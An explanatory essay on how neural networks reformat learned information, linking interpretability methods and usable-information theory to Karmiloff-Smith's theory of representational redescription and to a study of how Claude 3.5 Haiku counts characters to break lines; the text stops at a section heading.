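# How neural networks change the format of what they have learned, and whether inspection can show it

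## Information, format and the parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input first becomes a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what the lists in the middle should look like, and two networks that behave the same can store what they have learned in quite different ways.

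The difference between information and format matters because a list of numbers can contain a fact in a form that the rest of the network cannot use. A telephone directory sorted by surname gives the owner of every number, but someone who has only the number must search entry by entry to find the name. A directory with the same entries sorted by number contains the same information in a different format, and finding the name in it takes seconds.

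The activations of a network are the numbers it computes between input and output. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that later parts of the network use. Its format is how it arranges the information, which determines how simple a reader can be and still extract it. A reader here is any function that takes the activations and returns an answer, such as the next layer or a tool that a researcher attaches to the network.

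The condition about use is needed because almost any variable in a big system correlates with almost any other, and so carries information about it. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and that the internal state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates by the map does nothing related to the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

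### Inside a transformer

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

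Each block of layers begins with attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. A head moves information between token positions. It multiplies the residual stream x_j at each position j by a matrix to get a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j. For each position i, it takes a weighted sum of these vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at i. The weights A_ij come from comparing a "query" vector computed at position i with a "key" vector computed at position j. In a language model, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Each head works with a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

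The rest of the block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies the result by another matrix. The MLP works on each position separately, and so does the normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters a layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) proves that, as a result, a difference between two prompts can reach a new position only through attention. A transformer with no layers, and so no attention, maps each token's vector straight to a prediction, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

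After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the stream changes across layers. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication can extract the next-token prediction from it.

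### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Much research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. If feature 1 has strength f₁ and direction w₁, and so on, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this the natural format for a neural network. Matrix multiplication makes up most of what a network does, and a single multiplication can measure how far a vector extends along a direction.

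The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Format is a relation between a vector and the components that read it, so knowing which coordinates are large does not reveal it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. It collects cases that refute the strong version. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some place the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. When a continuous quantity such as a count lies along a curve or surface like this, the shape is called a feature manifold. These cases do not refute the weak version, but Lee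 and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, because it is so hard to refute.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but networks can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In one toy experiment, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was only rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them, so a reading of one feature picked up a little of the others. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues give superposition as one reason why single neurons often respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. They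 train a dictionary, a large set of sparsely active features, to separate these mixtures.

How much of a feature can be recovered depends on the tool used. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two rarely active features stored in a single dimension. If neither feature is ever negative and the stored value is h = f₁ − f₂, a decoder can estimate the first as relu(h) and the second as relu(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These estimates are wrong only when both features are active at once, and as the features get rarer they account for nearly all the variance in each. The best linear decoder accounts for half, since it can only rescale h, and half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that a network can represent features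 linearly without making them linearly accessible.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. If a linear probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it was not trained on, then the activations carry part of speech in a format that a linear model can use. The result can depend on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one description from the other, but only the second was in a format that a linear probe could read accurately.

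The logit lens, as *MicroLens* (2026) defines it, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It needs no training. The readout shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, and in early layers the readout is often gibberish. The Jacobian lens, a newer method, corrects for changes in what directions mean between layers.

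Probes and lenses can show that a property is readable from a network's activations, but not whether it affects the output. To test that, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and seeing whether the output changes. Ablation removes something, for example by setting the component along one direction to zero. Steering adds a direction. When researchers turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, it wrote more about the bridge. Swapping, also known as activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it had on a different prompt. If the model then answers as it would have answered the other prompt, that activation carried the information that made the answers differ. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such experiments test whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally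 relevant for a behaviour, always on a specified distribution of inputs. Shi and colleagues similarly put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, and they accept claims near the top only with an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

### What a layer cannot add

Information theory defines exactly how much information one variable carries about another. The entropy H(Y) of a variable Y is the average surprise at learning its value, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average surprise left for someone who already knows X. The mutual information is the difference, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). This definition allows that person any amount and any kind of computation to predict Y from X.

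By the data processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. A layer with fixed weights is such a function, so it cannot add information about the input or anything related to it. If two inputs produce the same activations, no later layer can tell them apart. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calculates the loss from one such collision. Two texts are equally likely, and a given token follows one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the network maps both texts to the same vector, the best possible prediction is fifty-fifty, which adds about 0.53 bits of surprise per prediction however good the final step is.

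In a transformer, the inequality holds for the residual streams at all token positions taken together, but not for a single position. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts with no information about France and must end with enough to predict "Paris". Attention brings in that information from another position, so the information at one position can increase with depth even though the total cannot.

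The total amount of information hardly falls either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely maps different prompts to different vectors at the last position. The weight settings that give two prompts the same vector form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids that set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not move the weights into it. The proof needs smooth activation functions, and deliberate rounding of the numbers can break it. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at a chosen layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*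 (2026) notes that this inverse problem has a single correct answer and that the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure what the layers achieve. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had already pointed it out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If every sentence gets its own vectors, then BERT, a widely used language model of the time, holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They also argued, against common practice, that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Anyone who prefers simple probes must want to measure something else, namely ease of extraction, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a formal definition of it.

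### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits. They fix a family V of permitted readers. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, −log of the probability given to the true answer, that any reader in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. Usable information is the gap:

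I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality fails, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the ciphertext as from the plain text, but a reader that only handles ordinary language learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts it.

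A network with two hidden units shows the same effect in full. Its inputs are two independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and its target is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hidden units compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

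The XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two input bits determine it, and so do the two hidden units, because the last two columns agree. Mutual information with the XOR is therefore 1 bit both before and after the layer.

Now let V be the linear readers, each of which computes a score, a weighted sum plus a constant, and turns it into a probability with the logistic function. On the raw bits, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) always have the same sum as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), so no linear reader can give low scores to the first pair and high scores to the second, as XOR requires. A confident mistake also raises the surprise more than a confident correct answer lowers it, so the best linear reader has zero weights and gives a probability of one half for every input. Its surprise is 1 bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is 0. On the hidden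 units, the score k(h₁ − 2h₂ − ½) is positive exactly when the XOR is 1. As k grows, the surprise falls towards 0, so the usable information is 1 bit.

The layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same code, so it keeps only 1.5 of the 2 bits in the input, but it increases the usable information about the XOR. A linear reader gets zero usable information about the XOR from the raw input, but a reader with one hidden layer of ReLUs gets the full bit, because it can compute the two hidden units itself. The zero also depends on the scoring rule, since a linear reader graded on accuracy could be right three times out of four by answering "yes" whenever either bit is on.

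In practice, the interesting family of readers is the one that resembles the rest of the network. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) uses readers built from the same operations as later layers, affine maps and elementwise nonlinearities, and shows that usable information measured this way never exceeds the mutual information. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) substitutes the hidden state of each layer of a language model for X in turn, which gives a curve over depth. Such curves are feasible because the error in estimating Xu and colleagues' quantity has a bound that shrinks as the sample grows, provided the family of readers is not too complex, whereas Shannon's mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors.

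### Change of format and redescription

A change of format makes information easier or harder for a given kind of reader to extract. A claim that the format has changed must therefore specify the kind of reader. For example, the XOR layer lets a linear reader solve a problem it otherwise could not, but makes almost no difference to a reader with its own hidden units.

Conversions between layers happen within a single pass through the network, while the weights stay fixed. Conversions also happen between modules, the parts of a system with their own jobs, such as an image encoder that feeds a language model. The data processing inequality applies there too. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) analyses vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, and proves that a set of backbone layers carries no more information about the action than the earliest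 layer in the set. If also passing on the later layers helps, the reason must be their format. Training also causes conversions by changing the weights, so the same input gets a different representation at the same layer.

Redescription is a narrower term from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's theory of how children's knowledge changes. It means a change of format that makes knowledge available to tasks or parts of the system beyond those that first used it. The XOR layer does not qualify, because training shaped it for a single output and only that output reads it. The conversion would become a redescription if a second task also needed the XOR and the part of the network handling that task read it from the same two hidden units. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a network might benefit from such an arrangement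 because a common format lets it write an intermediate result once for many processes to read.

To show a change of format, a researcher only needs to fix a family of readers and measure usable information before and after. To show a redescription, the researcher must also find the second user and intervene on the shared representation, to rule out that the second user recomputes the answer from the input.

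## Representational redescription: the theory and the tests it sets

Karmiloff-Smith proposed redescription to explain why children keep changing after they have mastered something. Many children who already use a word correctly, or can balance every block on a narrow support, start to make new mistakes even though they have no obvious reason to change. They later return to the correct behaviour and can now explain it. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that behaviour and representation can change separately, and that psychologists who stop watching when the child succeeds miss the more important change.

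Brook's *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (1998) retells an informal example from Karmiloff-Smith's 1992 book *Beyond Modularity*. Someone who has just learned a piece of music can play it through from the beginning, perhaps louder or softer, but can do little else with it. With time, the player can start in the middle, stress one phrase or improvise. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, the player has by then stored the piece in a second form, whose parts can be used separately.

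### Implicit and explicit levels

*From meta-processes to conscious access* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1986) distinguishes four levels of representation, which her book later labelled I, E1, E2 and E3. At the implicit level, I, knowledge exists only inside a procedure that runs as a whole or not at all. Young children who have just learned to count behave this way. If they count a row of objects and then see an identical row, they start again from one. They count when asked "How many?" but do not pick out the last number as the answer.

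Redescription copies the procedure into a new form at level E1. The copy loses some detail, but other processes can now access its components and compare them with those of other procedures. The original remains available for when speed matters. Karmiloff-Smith compares this with an AI program from the 1960s that solved picture analogies by describing a drawing as points, then as lines, then as shapes. Each new description left out some detail but suited the task better, much as the XOR layer's representation did.

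Despite the name, E1 knowledge is unconscious. At the next level, E2, knowledge is conscious but not verbal, as when people can draw a diagram of something they cannot describe. At E3, the highest level, the mind translates knowledge from different codes, such as the spatial and the linguistic, into a common code close enough to language for the child to state it. Most research on children's awareness relies on what they say, so little evidence separates E2 from E3, and most presentations of the theory treat them together.

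### Mastery, regression and recovery

French uses the same word, *un*, for "a" and "one", so *un mouchoir* can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Children learn both uses from adults and soon get them right. In Karmiloff-Smith's account, they do this in phase 1 with separate procedures that produce the same sound, and they have no stored record that the word is the same.

In phase 2, children begin to say *un de mouchoir* when they mean "one handkerchief", and keep *un mouchoir* for "a handkerchief". Adults do not say *un de mouchoir*, so the children are not copying it. Karmiloff-Smith infers that they have redescribed both procedures at level E1 and linked them, without being aware of it. The extra word helps them keep the meanings apart while the link is new. Children in this phase also correct sentences of their own that were already grammatical and clear. The argument depends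 on *un de mouchoir* appearing after correct use, because if it came first it would look like a beginner's mistake.

In phase 3 the extra word disappears. The child sounds exactly as in phase 1, but now draws on linked representations, and can later link *un* with *le* ("the"), so that choosing one also means not choosing the other. A child can be in phase 1 for one word and phase 3 for another, so the phases don't correspond to ages, and the cycle starts again with each new piece of language.

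Her other well-known example comes from a 1975 study with Bärbel Inhelder, in which children balanced blocks on a narrow support. Some blocks had hidden weights at one end. Four-year-olds and eight-year-olds could balance all of them. Children of about six put every block down at its geometric centre and said the weighted ones could not be balanced. When the experimenters asked these children to close their eyes, they went by feel and balanced every block. They also succeeded when the blocks were part of a house they were building. So these children still had the old skill alongside their new theory that things balance in the middle. This is good evidence that one child can hold two representations of the same task, but weaker evidence that the child made the theory by redescribing the skill, since a child could also arrive at it by watching many ordinary blocks balance in the middle.

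Karmiloff-Smith's most distinctive claim is that stable success is the cue for a child to redescribe a procedure. Failure matters earlier, in phase 1, when the child is still building the procedure. Other psychologists had linked awareness of language to the detection of errors. She objected that, if they were right, a child who learned some part of language without failing could never become aware of it. A child who already says *un mouchoir* correctly, for example, gets no negative feedback that would explain a change.

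### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

In 1987 the psychologist James McClelland presented a neural network that learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, it used only weight at first and later used distance as well. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recalls that Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had modelled implicit knowledge but left out the redescription.

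Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark set out this objection in a 1993 paper, *The Cognizer's Innards*. They argued that a trained network stops at the point where a person would begin to redescribe what they had learned. The network has "knowledge in the system" but not "knowledge to the system". McClelland's network, for example, may have combined weight and distance in its connections, but it could not use that combination to work out where to move a weight to balance the scale. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) uses the same contrast to define redescription as the process by which information in a cognitive system becomes explicit knowledge to that system.

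Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, illustrates the contrast with a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This behavior has a clear evolutionary reason, but the cuckoo does not understand it.

Brook reports that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith required a model of redescription to begin manipulating its own representations spontaneously, keep the results of earlier learning, and form new structured representations that other processes can operate on. They suggested copying a trained network and pruning the least useful units from the copy, which would give a leaner version to work with and keep the original intact. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubted that this would help. A simple network merges the steps of a procedure, and removing units would not obviously separate them. Children also do not seem to copy knowledge on the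 scale of a whole network. In one study, many six-year-olds asked to use dolls to show a grandmother chose a child and a grey-haired woman, as if they had copied "mother" and changed the age. Abrahamsen pointed out that such a copy corresponds to only one pass through a network.

### A new representation or a new way of using an old one

Abrahamsen also doubted that the children's behaviour required new representations. She imagined a girl called Paloma who has learned to draw a person as one fluent routine. Asked to draw a man who does not exist, Paloma leaves off a leg. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would say that she has redescribed the routine and can now access its parts. Abrahamsen's alternative is that Paloma already had the concept LEG and has acquired a general process that uses it to find the right place in the old routine. Adding a few flexible processes is more economical than adding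 new representations for every skill. But Abrahamsen admitted that a general process ought to improve all skills at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith found that they change one by one.

Carassa and Tirassa (1994) made a similar criticism, arguing that the theory describes how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it.

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) makes this emphasis on processing more precise for neural networks. An ordinary trained network performs what Shea calls content-specific computation. It maps different regions of inputs to different outputs, and what it does in one region gives little guidance about what it should do elsewhere. A non-content-specific computation applies the same principle to all inputs, whatever they are about. Some game-playing systems, for example, store every situation they have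 met with the reward that followed, and estimate the value of a new situation by averaging the rewards of the most similar stored ones. The averaging rule is the same for every game. Content-specific computation is fast but needs a lot of training and risks overwriting old skills, while a store of memories allows learning from a single case but takes longer to search as it grows. Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them.

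Behaviour alone could hardly settle the dispute about Paloma, because both accounts predict a man with a missing leg. In a network, researchers can also look for the new representation by measuring usable information.

### Two attempts to build it

Shultz (1994), in *The challenge of representational redescription*, replied that Karmiloff-Smith had underestimated how much some existing models already redescribed their knowledge, and that much of the challenge was to produce psychological evidence convincing enough to be worth modelling. Shultz had modelled child development with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that starts with a small network and adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit receives the outputs of the earlier ones, whose input weights stay fixed, so the network builds new representations on top of old ones without destroying them.

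Brook tested whether this amounts to redescription, looking only at the step from I to E1. One network learned the functions of French articles, and Brook found signs of redescription in its errors and in the changing role of its article representations. Another learned to count short sequences, to give the total without counting aloud, and to compare two totals. Training on one of these tasks helped somewhat with another. But in a further experiment, networks learned artificial grammars with the same structure and different symbols, and the results suggested that this transfer depended on the inputs looking alike, which is a serious problem for a theory about knowledge coming free of its first context. The algorithm also differs from Karmiloff-Smith's theory in its trigger, since it responds to failure by adding a unit when the error has stopped falling and is still too high.

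Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a network that can operate on a description of its own skill. The network represents each task, such as playing poker to win, as a vector z, which it computes from examples of play or from a verbal instruction. A component called a hypernetwork, H, converts z into weights for a task network F. With those weights, F turns a hand of cards into a bet:

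bet = F_H(z)(hand)

Shared layers that encode the cards and decode the bet are left out here. To change the task, F takes the task vector itself as its input. Its weights now come from a vector m that stands for a transformation such as "switch to losing":

z′ = F_H(m)(z)

The network then plays with F_H(z′). Lampinen and McClelland trained the network on pairs of vectors, such as those for winning and losing at the same game, so that applying "lose" to the winning vector produced a vector close to the losing one. They wanted to know whether the transformation would work on a game that the network had never played to lose.

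The card experiment used five games with eight variants each. The network trained on all 40 variants except the four losing versions of poker. When it applied the "lose" transformation to poker, it earned an average of 85% of what an optimal player would earn. The 19 people who learned a similar game and then had to lose at it averaged 64% in both conditions. A network that worked only from a verbal description of each task fell to chance on losing poker.

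In another experiment, the network moved through a small grid and had to collect or push away coloured objects. During training, red objects always brought a reward and blue ones a penalty, and the test reversed these values. The network had practised the reversal only on other pairs of colours. It earned 88.0% of the best possible reward when collecting and 71.7% when pushing, though the confidence interval for pushing was wide (42% to 95%). The network that relied on descriptions alone scored −92.8% and −79.7%, so it mostly chose the wrong objects.

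The advantage did not hold when the task was to recognise shapes and the instruction turned "red triangle" into "cyan triangle". In that experiment, descriptions alone worked about as well, and every test concept had close relatives in the training set. The network could also use transformations it had never trained on. Given 60 examples of a new operation on polynomials, such as multiplying by a new constant, it scored 85.5% when applying the operation to unseen polynomials, on a scale where always answering zero scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. Using the old task vector unchanged scored 19.3%.

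McClelland sees the task vector as a more explicit version of knowledge that would otherwise be implicit in the weights. The vector does have two uses, since H uses it to play the game and F uses it to produce a different game. However, the network never converted its knowledge from implicit to explicit during its development, because Lampinen and McClelland designed it so that every game passed through the task vector from the first training step. McClelland also notes that Karmiloff-Smith saw redescription as something the learner does, whereas here Andrew Lampinen did it.

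### Five tests

Karmiloff-Smith's theory suggests five tests for a claim that a network has redescribed something it learned:

1. Prior skill: the network could already do the original task before the change.
2. Different format: the knowledge has become easier for a given kind of reader to extract.
3. Use outside the first task: another task or part of the network uses the same representation.
4. Reportability: the network can state the knowledge, and the statement depends on the representation behind the skill.
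5. Origin within the learner: the change comes from the learner's own processes, and nobody supplied the new form or the new use.

The least contested test is whether knowledge can be used outside the task in which it was first learned. Even Abrahamsen accepts that children gain access to knowledge that was previously available only within a procedure, and disputes only how. The test is hard to apply because, as Karmiloff-Smith warns, apparent generalisation can come from many separate copies of a procedure, one for each situation. This is another reason to intervene on the shared representation.

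Abrahamsen, Carassa and Tirassa question whether flexibility requires a different format. If Paloma's new process can read the old routine, she has gained flexibility without a change of format. A network that passes the test of outside use but fails the test for a change of format would support their view.

Prior skill is the most doubtful requirement. Brook reports a reply in which Scutt and O'Hara thought that the need to use knowledge in another domain, rather than stability in the first, drives redescription. Karmiloff-Smith also discusses a study of German-speaking children that fits the requirement poorly. Awareness of grammar predicted better performance five months later, but good performance did not predict later awareness. This does not refute her, since she claims only that mastery is necessary. She also said that redescription could still occur if her model of it was wrong about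 the timing of mastery. Lampinen and McClelland's network would fail a strict test of prior skill, because its training mixed the games and the transformations from the start.

A failure to report knowledge is weak evidence that it has not been redescribed, because E1 knowledge has already been through one redescription and the child still cannot state it. Karmiloff-Smith describes a study in which many children under ten denied that "the" was a word. Yet five-year-olds in another study could correctly repeat "the last sentence" of a story, so they must have had some grasp of what a sentence is. Successful reports can also mislead, since Karmiloff-Smith accepted that some knowledge reaches people in words to begin with. A language model may likewise describe a skill well because it has read descriptions of it, so the test requires a link between the statement and the skill.

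Karmiloff-Smith and Dennett disagreed about whether redescription originates within the learner. Dennett argued that it depends on learning a language. A child hears "Hot!" near the stove, repeats it before understanding it, and so acquires a label that the mind can later store, compare and think about. A polar bear deals skillfully with snow, but in his view it cannot consider snow in general, because it has no such labels. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought it more plausible that language is a product of the ability to redescribe. In 1994 Karmiloff-Smith said she had never claimed that redescription comes only from within.

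This test has to be weaker for artificial networks, because people choose the data and the objective that shape every weight. A fair version requires only that training did not directly reward the new use. Lampinen and McClelland's network fails even this version, because they chose losing as a transformation and trained the network to perform it on other games. It is harder to tell whether a large language model passes, because its training text covers so many tasks that the supposedly new use may have been among them.

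## How one language model counts characters to end a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text well, a language model has to predict where each line will end. Unlike a person, the model can't see the margin. It receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by their employer Anthropic, counts characters to decide when to end a line. They followed one piece of information through several changes of format, from input to output, and tested most of the steps with interventions.

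In one prompt, the lines have a limit of 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

To end a line in the right place, the model needs the number of characters since the last newline (c), the maximum line width (w) and the length of the next word (n). The line has r = w − c characters left, and it should end when n is greater than r. The tokens already determine c and w, so the layers only have to put them into a format that makes the comparison easy.

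Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, with maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines correctly with high probability by the third line.

### The count lies on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count (R² = 0.985). This suggests that the model stores the count as a position along a single direction.

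Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with a character count of 1, then over all tokens with a count of 2, and so on up to 150. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that six directions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. In those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, called a feature manifold, which looks like a helix in the first three. They would lie along a straight line if the model represented the count along a single direction.

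The probe can still do well because the curve moves steadily in some direction as it twists, just as a person's height on a spiral staircase is enough to work out how many steps they have climbed. A high score shows that a linear probe can extract the count, but it doesn't show the shape of the representation.

A learned dictionary with 10 million features also describes the same curve. Ten of its features respond to the count, each over a limited range. On the aluminum prompt, for example, one active feature covers counts of about 35 to 55 and another covers 45 to 65. Usually two or three neighbouring features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ranges get wider as the count grows, as they do for neurons that respond to number in animal brains. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream from these ten features alone, they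 got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the ranges probably do not depend much on the dictionary.

The count is also approximate. A probe that had to choose among all 150 values was typically off by about 5 characters.

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that span it from one early layer, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the count on the aluminum prompt. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c the average at some other count c, the new activation is

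a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this replacement at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, setting the earlier token's count 6 lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing the count by altering the activation only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model ended the line.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the curve, though the replacement used a single prompt. Directions that principal component analysis finds can also carry unrelated features in superposition, so removing them could cause damage unrelated to counting. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its directions.

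### Why the curve ripples

Storing 150 counts along a single direction would work poorly. The model would have to space neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise, so the vector for 150 would be much longer than the vector for 1. The rescaling before each layer would also remove most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions, and noise in the estimate would be as likely to turn 42 into a distant count as into 43.

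A better format makes neighbouring counts similar and distant counts unrelated, in as few dimensions as possible. Gurnee and colleagues study a version in which the counts lie on a closed loop, so that similarity depends only on the distance d between two counts. Any similarity pattern of this kind is a sum of a constant and cosine waves. The constant takes one dimension and each wave takes two. A sharp peak at d = 0 needs many waves, but five dimensions have room for only the constant and the two slowest. For a very sharp peak, the best approximation is close to

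s(d) = [1 + 2cos(2πd/150) + 2cos(4πd/150)] / 5

This gives a similarity of 1 at distance 0 and 0 at distance 30, as intended. But the similarity then falls to about −0.25 at distance 45 and rises to 0.2 at distance 75, when it should stay at 0. Leaving out the faster waves causes these ripples. Engineers call the same effect "ringing" when it follows a sharp peak in a filtered signal. In space, the corresponding curve bends back and forth as it goes round.

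In Haiku, vectors for moderately distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and vectors for still more distant counts become slightly similar again. The same ripples appeared in a simulation with 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled all the others. The cosine account is close but not exact, because it ignores the widening of the ranges. Waves capture at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible.

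So the curve has about the shape that an efficient format would have, but this does not show that efficiency caused it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives similar curves for dates and places from the statistics of text. For example, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. This explanation does not carry over directly to character counts, which do not appear as words in wrapped text, but the ripples in a curve are not enough to show what produced it.

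### Many heads build the curve together

The vector for each token already encodes the token's length before the first layer. Attention heads have to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline.

Gurnee and colleagues describe how a single head could, in principle, count the characters in a line. The head gives a small weight α to each token since the newline and the rest of its attention to the newline itself. The newline contributes nothing, and a token of length ℓ contributes ℓ times a fixed vector u. The output is then α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …)u = αcu, where c is the character count. This is the thermometer format, because the output is proportional to the count and always points in the direction u. The method fails once the line has more than 1/α tokens, because attention weights can't sum to more than 1.

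An attention head only adds up linearly transformed inputs, so its output can curve only about as much as its inputs already do. Several heads together can produce more curvature. In layer 0, the outputs of the five most important heads each move along a nearly straight path as the count grows, but the heads are active over different parts of the line of text. When one head's output levels off, another's is still changing in its own direction, so their sum curves.

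The head L0H1, for example, puts all its attention on the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. Meanwhile, it adds to the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses those for 30 to 80, which is a reasonable guess because three tokens total about 15 characters on average. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once no attention remains on the newline, the line must have about eight tokens, and the head defaults to a count of about 40. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are shorter than 4 characters and raises it if they have 5 or more.

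The other heads do something similar with different starting points. Heads in layer 1 repeat the process and also use the estimate from layer 0, which makes the curve bend more sharply and the count more precise. The five heads of layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97. This description leaves out the MLPs because attention affected the count about four times as much.

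### Rotating the count onto the width

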